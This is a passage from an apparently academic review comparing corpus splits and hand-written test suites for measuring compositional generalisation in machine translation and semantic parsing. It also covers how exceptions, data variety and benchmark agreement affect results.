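A split of Europarl gives one score for more than 20,000 test sentences, and that score does not show which combinations of words the model got wrong. Researchers who want to know this can write the test sentences themselves and choose which combinations to test, but these sentences are less realistic and take more work.

### How CoGnition builds new phrases

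CoGnition, an English–Chinese test, puts new phrases into sentences that people wrote. Li, Yin and colleagues introduced it in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They wanted errors to come from combining words, not from rare words, ambiguity or complicated grammar. They started with about 100,000 five-sentence stories about daily life and kept the sentences of up to 20 words that used only the collection's 2,000 most common words. This left 216,246 of the 532,093 sentences.

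CoGnition's text is much less varied than ordinary text. Moisio and colleagues counted about 30,000 dictionary forms in a Europarl sample of similar size, compared with CoGnition's 1,700. The Chinese translations are also unusually literal, because Li and colleagues had translators correct machine translations and told them to translate every English word.

For the test phrases, they chose 74 atoms with fairly consistent Chinese translations, including 19 verbs, 19 nouns and 11 adjectives. The modifiers "he liked", "at the store" and "on the floor" count as one atom each. They combined the atoms in twelve patterns, from a determiner and a noun ("the waiter") to a verb phrase with five atoms ("saw the dirty car he liked"). After removing ungrammatical phrases, they had 2,160 left, fewer than 1% of which occur in the training data.

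Each phrase replaces another of the same type in five sentences based on the training set. For example, "liked the building" appears in "she said she liked the building!" This gives 10,800 test sentences that are familiar apart from one phrase.

### Which phrases the model got wrong

Li and colleagues trained a Transformer on 196,246 sentence pairs. Translators then judged only the test phrase in each translation. The model mistranslated the phrase in 27% of the test sentences, and it mistranslated 62% of the phrases in at least one of their five sentences. The second figure is much higher because the model often translated a phrase correctly in one sentence and incorrectly in another, which means it could combine the words, but not reliably.

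The error rate was 4.5% for phrases with two atoms, 13.7% for three and 36.6% for five. Adding an adjective raised it by 2.7 percentage points on average, while adding a modifier such as "he liked" raised it by 19.8. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to word order. In Chinese, "the small dog" keeps its order, but in "the dog he liked" the modifier has to move in front of the noun.

It is less clear how many of the errors are due to novelty. BLEU fell from 69.6 on ordinary test sentences to 48.7 on the sentences with new phrases. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the new phrases, because the model scored 99.7 on the training sentences that supplied the contexts. But a score that high means the model had practically memorised those sentences, and any change to a memorised sentence might lower the score. Some of the new sentences also describe improbable scenes, such as "he jumped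 from the bench towards the large airplane on the floor", which may be harder to translate even if the model can combine the words.

Judging single phrases reveals errors that BLEU scores miss. In one sentence, the model translated peanut butter "on the ball" as peanut butter on the field, and the translation still scored 61.4 BLEU. The specialised model that Zheng and Lapata built for ReaCT beat a Transformer by only 1.5 BLEU points on CoGnition's new phrases, but it cut the phrase error rate from 23.4% to 16.0%.

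### Testing new structures in English–Japanese translation

CoGnition contains many new combinations of words but few new structures. Zheng and Lapata looked for sequences of two parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun, that occur in a test set but never in training. They found one in CoGnition and 76 in ReaCT.

Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2024), in *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation*, built an English–Japanese test called SGET to test structural generalisation. They rejected automatic splits because a structural test requires strict control over what occurs in training. A grammar generates all the English sentences, including those used for training, and hand-written rules and a dictionary translate them into Japanese. SGET is therefore rule-generated like COGS, but its outputs are translations instead of formulas. Japanese often allows several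 word orders, but SGET generally accepts only one, so translations can be scored by exact match.

Kumon and colleagues trained a Transformer from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 2, a pretrained language model. Both got over 99% of ordinary test sentences right. On new combinations, the Transformer scored 48.7% and Llama 2 scored 80.6%, though Llama 2's pretraining data may have included some of the structures. One group of tests extends to other modifiers the COGS case of prepositional phrases in subjects, as in "The baby in the room cried".

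| Modifier in the subject | Transformer | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 68.4% | 96.5% |
| Prepositional phrase | 11.9% | 93.6% |
| Relative clause | 1.2% | 75.9% |

Word order may be the reason here too, since Japanese keeps an adjective before its noun but moves "in the room" before "baby". Adjectives are also shorter, but length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Transformer got 99.5% right when a noun had more adjectives than any in training, but only 10.5% when prepositional phrases were nested more deeply than in training. The CoGnition and SGET results agree on this point despite different target languages and training data, which is fairly good evidence that reordering is hard for small Transformers.

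Kumon and colleagues also tested whether unnatural sentences affect the results. They replaced implausible nouns using a Japanese dictionary of verbs and the nouns that go with them. Llama 2 scored 80.6% with the replacements and 79.1% without them, which suggests that implausible nouns do little harm. They concluded that synthetic data are good enough, but this goes too far, because they compared only short sentences from the same grammar and did not test any real text.

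### Running one suite on many systems

Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) make the general case for hand-written sentences in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*. Each of their 108 English sentences is meant to test "one and only one system capability" in translation into French. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", annotators judge only whether the French verb agrees with its subject. Three native speakers gave the same answer for almost 90% of the translations.

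Such a suite can reveal differences that an average score misses. Two older systems were 2.3 BLEU points apart, but their success rates on the suite differed by only one percentage point. A neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points higher than the better of the two, but its success rate on the suite was 21 percentage points higher. Isabelle and colleagues acknowledge that, because the question is narrow, a faulty translation passes if the fault is outside the part being tested.

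Anyone can reuse hand-written test sentences on a new system without training it. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) used 506 sentences to test Google's and DeepL's systems on two dates about three months apart. The machine translation conference WMT (2026) sends test suites to the developers of all the systems in its general translation task and returns the translations to the suites' writers. In the 2025 round, *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading systems on 465 hand-written items covering 55 phenomena. Even the best systems sometimes kept English word order in their Russian translations.

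However, these suites do not necessarily test compositional generalisation. Nobody outside Google knows which phrases its system saw in training, so the system may have memorised a correct translation. A wrong translation shows which rule the output broke, but not why. Moisio and colleagues raised a Transformer's accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects from about 2% to 92% by adding other kinds of noun phrase to its training data, so a failure can come from the training data rather than the type of model.

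### One verb and one object in both kinds of test

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can translate "visited the lawyer" when it has seen "visited" and "lawyer" in training but never this combination.

Researchers who split a corpus cannot choose which phrase to test. The phrase has to occur in the corpus, and the algorithm has to put it in the test set. Suppose Europarl contains the sentence "Last week I visited the lawyer of an imprisoned journalist", and the algorithm puts it in the test set. In a maximum-divergence split, no training sentence then has "lawyer" as the object of "visit", although both words occur in training. The researchers train a model to translate into German, have it translate more than 20,000 sentences, and get a chrF2++ score of about 50.

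If the model wrote "hired" instead of "visited", the score would hardly change. The researchers could find the mistake by looking up the sentence. But "imprisoned journalist" might also be new, and from a single example they couldn't tell whether the new object, the rest of the sentence or something else caused the mistake.

With CoGnition's method, researchers would put "visited the lawyer" into five sentences from the training set and have someone check how the phrase is translated in each. If it is mistranslated in two of them, they can replace "lawyer" with "doctor", or add an adjective, and see whether the errors disappear or increase. This takes a few minutes and requires no retraining.

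However, they would not know how often such errors occur in real text, because they picked the phrase and the sentences themselves. A result from sentences of at most 20 simple words is also weak evidence about parliamentary speeches. The split is stronger here because its score reflects thousands of pairs of words that people actually used together.

### A point-by-point comparison

The table compares the maximum-divergence splits of Europarl with hand-written suites, mainly CoGnition.

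| | Partitioned corpus | Hand-written suite |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Programs do nearly all the work | People write or check sentences and translations |
| Coverage | About 400,000 compounds of two words and a relation | 2,160 phrases in twelve patterns |
| Diagnosis | One average per test set | An error rate for each phrase and pattern |
| Naturalness | Real sentences | Grammatical but sometimes odd sentences |
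| New languages | Needs a large translated corpus, and a parser for the source language | Needs someone who knows the language well |
| Parser | Every count depends on it | Optional, and people can correct its mistakes |
| Training data | Researchers must control it and retrain for each split | Needs control only to establish that a phrase is new |
| Scoring | Automatic overlap with a reference | Human judgement or rules written for each item |

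The numbers overstate the difference in coverage. Europarl's compounds all have the same form, while CoGnition's phrases can have up to seven words. SGET and the Russian suite cover dozens of constructions that a count of word pairs does not distinguish. But someone has to think of each construction and write it. For their 2026 experiments, Moisio and colleagues stopped at five natural kinds of noun phrase because writing rules for more would have been "a significant amount of work".

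CoGnition also used a parser, to find phrases in the training sentences that the new ones could replace. Translators then read all 10,800 test sentences, so they could have noticed nonsense caused by parsing errors. Nobody reads the hundreds of thousands of sentences in a split of Europarl, so such errors stay in the count.

A test suite can be written for a small language even when there is too little parallel text to split. For Luxembourgish, which has about 320,000 speakers, Rehlinger (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Linguistic Evaluation of Low-Resource Luxembourgish–English MT*, created a suite of 896 items, largely by translating sentences from a German suite and keeping the grammatical difficulty each was meant to test. GPT-5 passed 81% of the items, and the open model Gemma 3 passed 57%, or 65% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made Gemma 3 better with verb tenses but worse with idioms, and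 the fine-tuned model translated an expression meaning "calm down" as "Chill your nipples!" Rehlinger had only about 2,500 closely matching Luxembourgish–English sentence pairs from news articles, far too few to split as Moisio and colleagues split Europarl.

For large languages, existing corpora have the advantage over handwritten sentences. Moisio and colleagues parsed only the English side of Europarl, so they could cover four target languages without writing or translating anything. CoGnition has only Chinese translations, so a version for another language would need new ones.

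Scoring by hand is slow, so Li and colleagues also wrote an automatic scorer. It checks that the output contains an accepted Chinese translation of each atom and, in most cases, that the noun comes last. Compared with human judgements, it had a precision of 95% and a recall of 87%. Rehlinger's scoring combines both approaches. Written rules accept or reject the translations they cover, a person judges the others, and those judgements become new rules.

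### Is splitting a corpus "simple and inexpensive"?

Moisio and colleagues describe their method as "simple and inexpensive" to apply to other data sets and languages, which is true of the human labour. CoGnition's translators earned $32 an hour and corrected about 227,000 translations. If each correction took half a minute, they would have cost about $60,000 in total. But only 5% of those sentences belong to the test with new phrases, so a team that already had a translated corpus could build a similar test for a few thousand dollars, plus the cost of judging each model's output.

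Labour is also becoming a smaller obstacle. In 2026, WMT explicitly allowed participants to use large language models to write and score test suites, provided they disclose this and it does not bias the results. Bias is a risk because a model may write sentences that suit its own abilities or overlook mistakes it would make itself. Someone still has to check the items, but that is quicker than writing them.

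Testing with a split requires new training for every type of model. Moisio and colleagues used nine Europarl splits and four target languages, so they had to train 36 models, though the models were small and training was short. Comparing one more type of model on the same terms would take 24 training runs, even without the random splits. A hand-written suite requires no retraining, and the model only has to translate a few hundred or a few thousand sentences.

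The algorithm's memory requirements also limit what a split can test. The common words left out of the Europarl count presumably include most prepositions, so the algorithm does not control combinations such as "on" with "floor". Yet prepositional phrases were the hardest type in CoGnition, with an error rate of 38%, compared with 22% for both noun phrases and verb phrases. A researcher who writes a suite by hand can include prepositional phrases with no extra work.

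Splitting therefore takes little effort if the researchers have a large translated corpus and a good parser, and want to test small models they can train themselves. To test a pretrained model this way, they would have to change its pretraining data, which is usually impossible. Moisio and colleagues suggest keeping the training corpus fixed and choosing only the test sentences to reach the desired divergences, though they warn that extreme divergences may be harder to reach. ReaCT also keeps its training corpus fixed and needs no parser, but Zheng and Lapata had to train ten Transformers to select the test sentences.

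## Does irregular and varied text make composition harder?

Natural text is far more varied than SCAN or COGS, and models generalise much better when researchers add the right kind of variety to the training data. Researchers who test on natural text still usually expect its idioms, irregular forms and ambiguous words to make composition harder than in those data sets. The more limited evidence on exceptions suggests that networks can learn a rule despite many exceptions, although the exceptions may take longer to learn.

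### What "harder" could mean

One way irregular text could make composition harder is by weakening the evidence for a rule. A child who hears "went" and "sang" has less reason to infer that "-ed" forms the past tense than one who hears only "walked" and "jumped". Researchers can test this by varying the share of exceptions in the training data and measuring how well a model applies the rule to new items.

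Natural text may also be harder because the meaning of a word depends on its context, so a model has to do more than combine neighbouring parts. To measure this effect, researchers could train one model on a corpus and another on the same corpus with each sense of an ambiguous word marked as a separate word, then test both on the same new combinations. Moisio and colleagues (2026) leave the effects of ambiguity to future work.

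A third claim is that varied text mainly makes composition harder to measure, because when a sentence has several correct translations, it is hard to tell which outputs are wrong. When Dankers and colleagues read changed translations of recombined phrases by hand, only 40% contained an error. Researchers can gauge the effect by scoring the same outputs in several ways, including by human judgement. If the model's apparent weakness depends on the scoring method, the problem is at least partly one of measurement.

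### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

The linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle makes a precise prediction about exceptions. As *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) explains, a learner should adopt a rule only if

`e ≤ N / ln N`

where N is the number of different items the rule could apply to and e is the number of exceptions. For 16 items, the limit is 5.77. In an experiment by Shi and Emond, 14-month-old infants learned a word-order rule from 11 sentences that followed it and 5 that broke it, but not from 10 and 6. The tolerable share of exceptions shrinks as N grows, from 36% of 16 items to 14% of 1,000 and 11% of 10,000.

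In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) tested whether the same limit applies to a small Transformer. They trained it on strings of three nonsense words, each followed by the same words reordered. The rule turned ABC into BAC, and the exceptions turned it into ACB. The model often learned the rule even when there were more exceptions than the principle allows, and its accuracy showed no significant jump at the limit. Repetition also helped, although the limit depends only on the number of different items. With four passes through the data, the model learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, but with ten passes it began to learn from 2,000.

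This test was easy in one respect, because the model only had to prefer BAC to CAB, an order that never occurred in training. A model that had learned both BAC and ACB, without treating either as the rule, would also pass. The result shows that the model learned the pattern despite the exceptions, but not that it would choose the rule over the exception for a new item.

Exceptions may also be less disruptive than they seem because a learner can divide items into smaller classes. None of the five German plural endings covers enough nouns for a learner to treat the rest as exceptions, but a learner who sorts nouns by gender and sound can look for a regular ending within each group. How irregular a text is therefore depends partly on the categories the learner has formed.

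Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained a network to follow a curve (the rule) that was shifted upwards by 0.8 in one short stretch (the exception). The network partly learned the shift, drifted back towards the rule, and then recovered. The drift was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the training examples, but it almost disappeared at 40%. In the main experiment, the network kept getting better at the regular part while it got worse at the exceptions. Rare exceptions were thus harder to learn, but there was no sign that they interfered with learning the rule. One of the four curves tested produced almost no drift, so the effect also depends on the rule.

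Theoretical work supports a similar conclusion. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a learner whose training labels mostly follow a rule but are sometimes random. The random labels aren't marked, and the learner has to remember them while also applying the rule to new inputs. A model with enough spare capacity can do both, but in some simple models the best setting for learning the rule makes recall of the random labels worse. Deeper networks largely avoided this trade-off in an experiment with images.

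Neither study involves language, and in both the learner can apply the rule without combining parts. They make it less plausible that exceptions alone prevent a network from learning a rule, but they cannot show how much a given amount of irregularity reduces a translation model's performance.

### Languages with different amounts of structure

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) provide evidence closer to language in *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*. They used ten small languages that groups of people had invented while communicating in an earlier experiment. Each language has labels for four shapes moving in different directions. They measured a language's structure by how closely differences in spelling track differences in meaning. In the least structured languages, labels for the same shape moving in two directions, such as "kuim" and "goom",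 may have little in common. In the most structured ones, such labels share a part, as in "fest-ii" and "fest-ui".

People, GPT-3.5 and 1,000 small recurrent networks learned the same languages, with GPT-3.5 learning from examples in its prompt. All three named new scenes more systematically when the language had more structure. GPT-3.5 misremembered only 7% of the labels it had seen, while people misremembered 33%. It could therefore have relied on memory much more than people could, but structure still affected how it named new scenes.

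Part of this result follows from the scoring. New scenes had no correct label, so Galke and colleagues checked whether scenes with similar meanings received similar labels. A learner trained on a language without structure can hardly score well on this measure unless it invents some structure itself. The recurrent networks also reproduced structured languages faster and more accurately, which is better evidence because those labels could be checked against correct ones.

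Networks that invent their own codes provide weaker evidence that regularity helps generalisation. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, reports that such networks seemed to generalise well even when their codes were not compositional. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, offers a partial explanation. The codes may be compositional but contain variation, such as several expressions for one meaning, which the usual measures count as a lack of structure. Regularity predicted generalisation early in training, but the effect faded later.

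None of these experiments isolates the effect of exceptions. An unstructured language has no rules for exceptions to obscure, whereas English has strong rules with some exceptions. The experiments support the claim that structure helps a learner, but they provide little evidence of how much a few thousand idioms would hurt.

### Type diversity

The best evidence that variety helps comes from the 2026 paper by Moisio and colleagues, which defines the type diversity of a kind of phrase as the number of different constructions that build it. "A cat" and "the mice" both come from a construction that joins an article and a noun, while "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" come from one that adds a prepositional phrase. A million noun phrases of these two kinds would still have a type diversity of two. Each single word counts as one construction, so Patel and others raised the diversity of verbs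 when they added verbs to SCAN.

This makes it possible to compare words with structures. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three constructions for noun phrases. Moisio and colleagues suspected that this imbalance explains why Transformers did much worse on new structures than on words in new roles. To test this, they added constructions to the COGS training set and measured accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects, which they still kept out of training. Each row in the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

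| Added to the training data | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except more sentences of the original kinds | Mary saw a cat on a mat | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases in objects | saw a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | a small mouse that walked | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | big dogs | 69.3% |
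| Seven more verb tenses | a mouse that will walk | 73.3% |
| Two artificial constructions | dogs a1 a bone | 92.4% |

The amount of data does not explain the gains. The training set in the first row has 60% more sentences than the original, to match the size of the largest enriched set, but accuracy was no better. The small gain from adding tenses, less than half the standard deviation between training runs, also fits the hypothesis, because tenses do not create new kinds of noun phrase.

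Moisio and colleagues explain that seeing phrases in objects helps with phrases in subjects because the model has to infer that different noun phrases are interchangeable. If "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a cat on a mat" both occur as objects, and participial phrases also occur in subjects, the model has a reason to expect prepositional phrases in subjects too.

The table does not show which addition matters most, because Moisio and colleagues added the constructions in only one order, and results varied by up to 18 points between runs. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because the gain may come partly from similarity to the test case. In the artificial constructions, a made-up word links two nouns, much as "on" does, and the formula has nearly the same form as a prepositional phrase's.

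Results were less dramatic on SLOG, an extension of COGS that adds questions and relative clauses and focuses on new structures. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of the added noun phrases. Accuracy on one case with nested relative clauses rose from almost zero to about 80%, but accuracy on relative clauses in subjects reached only 1.8%.

SLOG also shows that a complication can help a model. Adding verb tenses made it better at questions such as "What did Emma say that the cat found?" Moisio and colleagues suggest that subject-verb agreement was part of the reason. The past tense "walked" is the same for one mouse or several, but the present tense uses "walks" for one and "walk" for several. When the data contain both plurals and the present tense, the verb form gives the model a clue to which words belong together.

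### A hundred and twenty versions of SCAN

To compare words and structures more strictly, Moisio and colleagues generated 120 training sets for SCAN. They varied the number of verbs, the number of verb-phrase patterns (such as "opposite") and the number of patterns that repeat or reorder three verb phrases. For each type, the models saw one item only in a simple example and were then tested on it in longer commands. The training sets were all about the same size, except one with no additions.

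Accuracy on all three types rose from 0–3% with little diversity to 60–90% with much more. New structures were no harder than new words when their types were equally diverse. This undermines the conclusion from COGS that structural generalisation is inherently harder for Transformers, at least in a language as simple as SCAN.

Other kinds of variety had mixed effects. Adding 90 verb-phrase patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% with ten added verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% with 90 added verbs. Moisio and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed size of the training set, since more constructions leave fewer examples of each.

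These results conflict with the view that compound divergence explains why composition is hard. Across the new versions of SCAN, accuracy and compound divergence rose together, with an average correlation of 0.94 for verbs, 0.96 for verb phrases and 0.89 for the larger patterns. Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as divergence rose on CFQ, but there divergence rose because the test became less familiar, not because the training data became more varied.

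Both findings can therefore be true, but we cannot judge from compound divergence whether natural text is hard. The high compound divergence of a random Europarl split comes partly from combinations absent from the training data, which should make the test harder. But some of it comes from combinations that occur only in training, and these may help the model learn how a type of word or phrase behaves.

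Moisio and colleagues think it plausible that the gap between words and structures is insignificant for Transformers trained on real text, because English has many more kinds of noun phrase than their richest data set. Their examples are possessives, compound nouns and phrases like "my friend Bob". This is a reasonable conjecture, but they didn't train any models on natural text, and accuracy in their experiments usually levelled off below 100%.

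### Why variety helps, and when it does not

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) suggests a reason for these gains. Li and Webb trained Transformers to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. Each model saw one complete example, such as "tok13 tok49 tok49", followed by the first two items of a new sequence. To test whether the model represented the rule itself, Li and Webb replaced its internal signal for one rule with the signal for the other, then counted how often it gave the answer that the other rule requires.

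With a vocabulary of 100 items, this swap changed the answer in only 5% of cases when there were two rules, but in 95% when there were ten. Increasing the vocabulary to 500 or more had a similar effect even with two rules. Models trained on less varied data still did well on ordinary test items, so they could solve the task without representing the rule abstractly. With much longer training, models with small vocabularies eventually developed the abstract representation too. Variety seems to lead a model to the rule sooner by making shortcuts less useful.

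Li and Webb also made some items appear only in role A and others only in role B. When every item was limited to one role, swapping the signal had almost no effect. COGS has a similar bias, because its prepositional phrases appear only in objects.

Variety can also make a test easier without making models better at composition. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. When every function was a random substitution of letters, models trained to give only the final answer got 0% on new sequences, even those with just two functions. With more varied functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, the same kind of model often did well.

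This happened because different sequences of the varied functions often have the same result. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy was about 80% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, and almost zero when none did. Models that wrote out each intermediate result did much better on new sequences of the same length, but they too got worse as the functions' positions in training and test grew further apart.

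Natural text is full of synonyms. A model trained on "bought a house" but not "purchased a residence" may still translate the second phrase well by treating the words as synonyms. Splits of real corpora do not account for this, because they class a combination as new whenever its words have not appeared together in the training data. Some of the new combinations in Europarl may therefore be close paraphrases of combinations in the training data.

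Not every kind of variety helps. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), adding more functions to a model's training tasks did not improve its performance on new ones and weakened what it learned from the original set. Additions probably help only if they show the model how the tested type behaves.

### Rare words and ambiguous words

Much of the variety in natural text comes from words that each occur only a few times. In their Europarl paper, Moisio and colleagues cite studies in which the performance of language models depended heavily on how often words occurred in training. They also cite LeBrun and others, who found that language models give rare but well-formed sentences too little probability and ill-formed ones too much. A model may therefore mishandle a new combination because one of the words was rare in its training data.

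But a long tail may also support generalisation. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman (2020) argued that a learner needs to memorise unusual examples to generalise as well as possible. An example unlike any other in the training data may be an error, or it may be the only specimen of a rare type. Any particular rare type is unlikely to come up in the test, but together the rare types make up a substantial part of it. A learner that memorises the unusual examples will therefore get some test cases right that it would miss if it treated those examples as noise.

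Chan and others (2022) add that an uneven distribution of this kind helps Transformers balance memorisation with inference from examples in a prompt. If every word were common, a model could simply memorise them all. A constant supply of rare words pushes it to learn from context as well, while memorisation remains useful for the common words.

More recent experiments also suggest that a long tail can help. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) compares training sets of 10,000 examples drawn from the same 5,000 chemical systems. The models' capacity for discovery rose with the share of systems that occurred only once. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), uneven frequencies can be an advantage because a model learns the most common items first. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law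 distributed features* (2025), however, making some of the lowest-level rules of an artificial grammar much more common than others did not change how quickly a Transformer improved with more data.

However, Feldman's argument is about new examples from the same source, which need not contain new combinations. Memorising "kick the bucket" helps a translator the next time someone uses the idiom, but it does not help with "kick the barrel". Memorisation helps composition at most indirectly. If a network can store "went" as a separate fact, it does not have to distort its past-tense rule to fit it.

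Chan and others found that words with several meanings help Transformers learn to use examples in a prompt, presumably because a model has to use context to interpret them. Other changes to the data can help with one task and hurt with another. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025), a model had to recognise the shape and colour of objects in new combinations. Limiting the number of colours in each training image raised its accuracy on shapes by up to 14.8%, but lowered its accuracy on colours by up to 14.3%.

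### Why Europarl and SCAN scores cannot be compared

Models lost only 4–8% of their score on the maximum-divergence splits of Europarl, while Lake and Baroni's best network fell from 99.8% to 1.2% when "jump" was new. The two tests differ in almost every respect, so these results don't show that natural text makes composition easier.

| | SCAN, "jump" split | Europarl, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|
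| Score | Whole output right or wrong | Overlap with a reference translation |
| Comparison test | Random split with very familiar combinations | Split with unusually familiar word pairs |
| New combinations | In every test command | Some of the word pairs in a sentence |
| Similar words in training | Three other verbs | Thousands of words |

The scoring alone can turn a small loss into a large one. Suppose a sentence has 16 word pairs and a model translates each pair correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. If that rate falls to 90% on a harder test, the share of correct pairs drops by about 8%, roughly the loss for German, but the share of sentences with no mistakes drops from 72% to 19%. chrF2++ gives partial credit in a similar way, though it doesn't count correct pairs.

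SCAN is scored by exact match, so a network that answers "jump opposite left and walk thrice" with RUN in place of JUMP scores zero, even though five of its six actions are right. This also makes it hard to compare two weak models, because both may score close to zero even if one gets much more of each output right.

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. The 4–8% figure is relative to the minimum-divergence split. The loss would be even smaller relative to a random split of Europarl, which already contains many new word pairs, whereas SCAN's random split contains hardly any.

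Europarl is both more irregular and more varied than SCAN, so even with the same scoring and baseline, researchers could not tell which property caused a difference in scores. They could separate the two effects by adding idioms and ambiguous words to the enriched versions of COGS while keeping the number of constructions and the size of the training set fixed.

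## Do artificial and natural tests agree about models?

Two tests whose scores can't be compared can still rank models in the same order. If artificial and natural tests did this, researchers could choose between models using the artificial tests, which are cheaper and better controlled, and the case for testing on natural text would be weaker. The main study of this question found little agreement between the two kinds of test. But the artificial tests also disagreed with one another, and the study does not establish that artificial data caused the disagreement.

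### Concurrence

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced concurrence, the correlation between two tests' scores for the same set of modelling approaches. An approach is an architecture together with a way of training it, and researchers train each approach afresh for every test. They often measure concurrence with Kendall's tau, which compares the approaches two at a time:

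`τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs`

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Liu and colleagues compared 20 approaches on 32 question-answering tests and treated a tau above 0.8 as high agreement. Tests with questions written by people generally agreed well, and so did some artificial ones, including one made of facts from the database Wikidata strung together without proper sentences. Agreement was poor for bAbI, a set of artificial stories on which most approaches either got nearly everything right or did no better than chance. Artificial tests can therefore agree with natural ones, but only if they require abilities that also separate the models on natural data.

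### Eighteen splits and six approaches

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, applied the method to compositional generalisation. They tested six approaches: two pretrained models, T5 and BART, and four others, namely a Transformer, two LSTMs and Neural-BTG, which combines a parser with a neural network and is designed for compositional tasks. They used two artificial data sets, SCAN and COGS, and two with questions written by people, GeoQuery and Spider. They took the GeoQuery and Spider splits from Shaw and colleagues. In total they compared 18 splits, which form 153 pairs.

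| Splits compared | Mean concurrence |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.22 |
| Natural with natural | 0.54 |
| Artificial with artificial | 0.22 |
| Artificial with natural | 0.19 |
| Same data set, different kind of split | 0.38 |
| Different data set, same kind of split | 0.32 |
| A split with itself, across training runs | 0.76 |

(Weighted by the number of pairs, the means for natural, artificial and mixed pairs imply an overall mean of about 0.26, not 0.22, but either figure is low.)

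The last row shows how much rankings change when researchers repeat the training from different random starting points. Rankings from two different splits are unlikely to agree better than rankings from repeated runs on one split, so Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold for high concurrence to 0.7, which only 10 pairs reached.

The gap between two models can be much larger on one test than on another. T5 got 95% on the "jump" split of SCAN and BART got 0.4%, but on new combinations in COGS they got 83% and 79%. On SCAN's length split, a small LSTM narrowly beat T5.

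Sun and colleagues interpret the difference between natural and artificial data in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write in their results that "splits of natural datasets concur much better than splits of synthetic datasets", but in their conclusion that comparing data sets of the same type, artificial or natural, does "not increase consistency". The conclusion is right about artificial data, where the mean is no higher than for all pairs, but wrong about natural data, where the mean is more than twice that for all pairs, though still below their threshold.

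### Why the natural splits agree

GeoQuery and Spider both contain questions written by people, but they also both require a model to turn a question into a database query, and Shaw and colleagues split both in the same ways. Agreement between results on the two datasets could therefore come from the task rather than from human authorship.

COGS helps separate the two explanations because it is artificial, but its task, turning a sentence into a formula, is similar to that of the natural splits. Averaging the pairwise values in the study's appendix gives a concurrence of 0.50 between COGS and the natural splits, almost the same as the 0.51 between GeoQuery and Spider. The average between SCAN and the natural splits is only about 0.1. The low figure for mixed pairs therefore comes mainly from SCAN, and there is no sign that models rank differently on data just because it is artificial.

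The length splits point the same way. COGS and GeoQuery agree at 0.54 on these, while GeoQuery and Spider agree at only 0.23.

However, tests that share a task do not always agree. Sun and colleagues also tested NACS, which reverses SCAN by giving the model the actions and asking for the command. NACS agreed surprisingly little with SCAN, except on the length split. BART, for example, scored 68% on the "jump" split of NACS.

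With only six approaches, a single model can also change the result a lot. Six approaches form 15 pairs, eight of which compare a pretrained model with one trained from scratch. If two tests both rank the pretrained models, T5 and BART, above the other four, and otherwise agree no more than chance, tau will be about 8/15, or 0.53, which is almost exactly the mean for natural splits.

T5 and BART take the first two places on six of the eight natural splits, and the average agreement among those six is 0.70. On the other two, Spider's random and length splits, BART comes last, and their average agreement with the six is 0.31. Since one of these two is a random split, BART's low rank on it is weak evidence of how it handles new combinations.

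### Near-zero scores and misplaced spaces

SCAN may agree poorly with the other data sets because many of its splits barely distinguish between the models. On "jump", every approach except T5 scored between 0% and 0.4%, so the order of the other five is mostly noise. bAbI has a similar problem. Neural-BTG got only 12% on SCAN's random split, so it never learned the task, and its rank on the harder splits is not evidence about compositional generalisation.

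Sun and colleagues checked whether very high or very low scores distorted their results, and found almost no correlation (0.026) between the average score on a pair of splits and the pair's concurrence. But an average can hide extreme scores. The mean on "jump" is 16% because T5 scores 95% and the other five scores are near zero.

A model's ranking can also depend on how the scoring treats spaces, which has nothing to do with composition. When Sun and colleagues required outputs to match the reference exactly, T5 got 0% on COGS because it put spaces in the wrong places. When they ignored harmless differences in spacing, it got 83% on the new combinations and came first.

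### Do compositional splits measure a separate ability?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that researchers can look for evidence of this by checking whether a test's results correlate with those of tests for similar abilities (convergent validity) and not with those of tests for unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). *BenchBrowser* (2026) points out that people often assume convergent validity without testing it.

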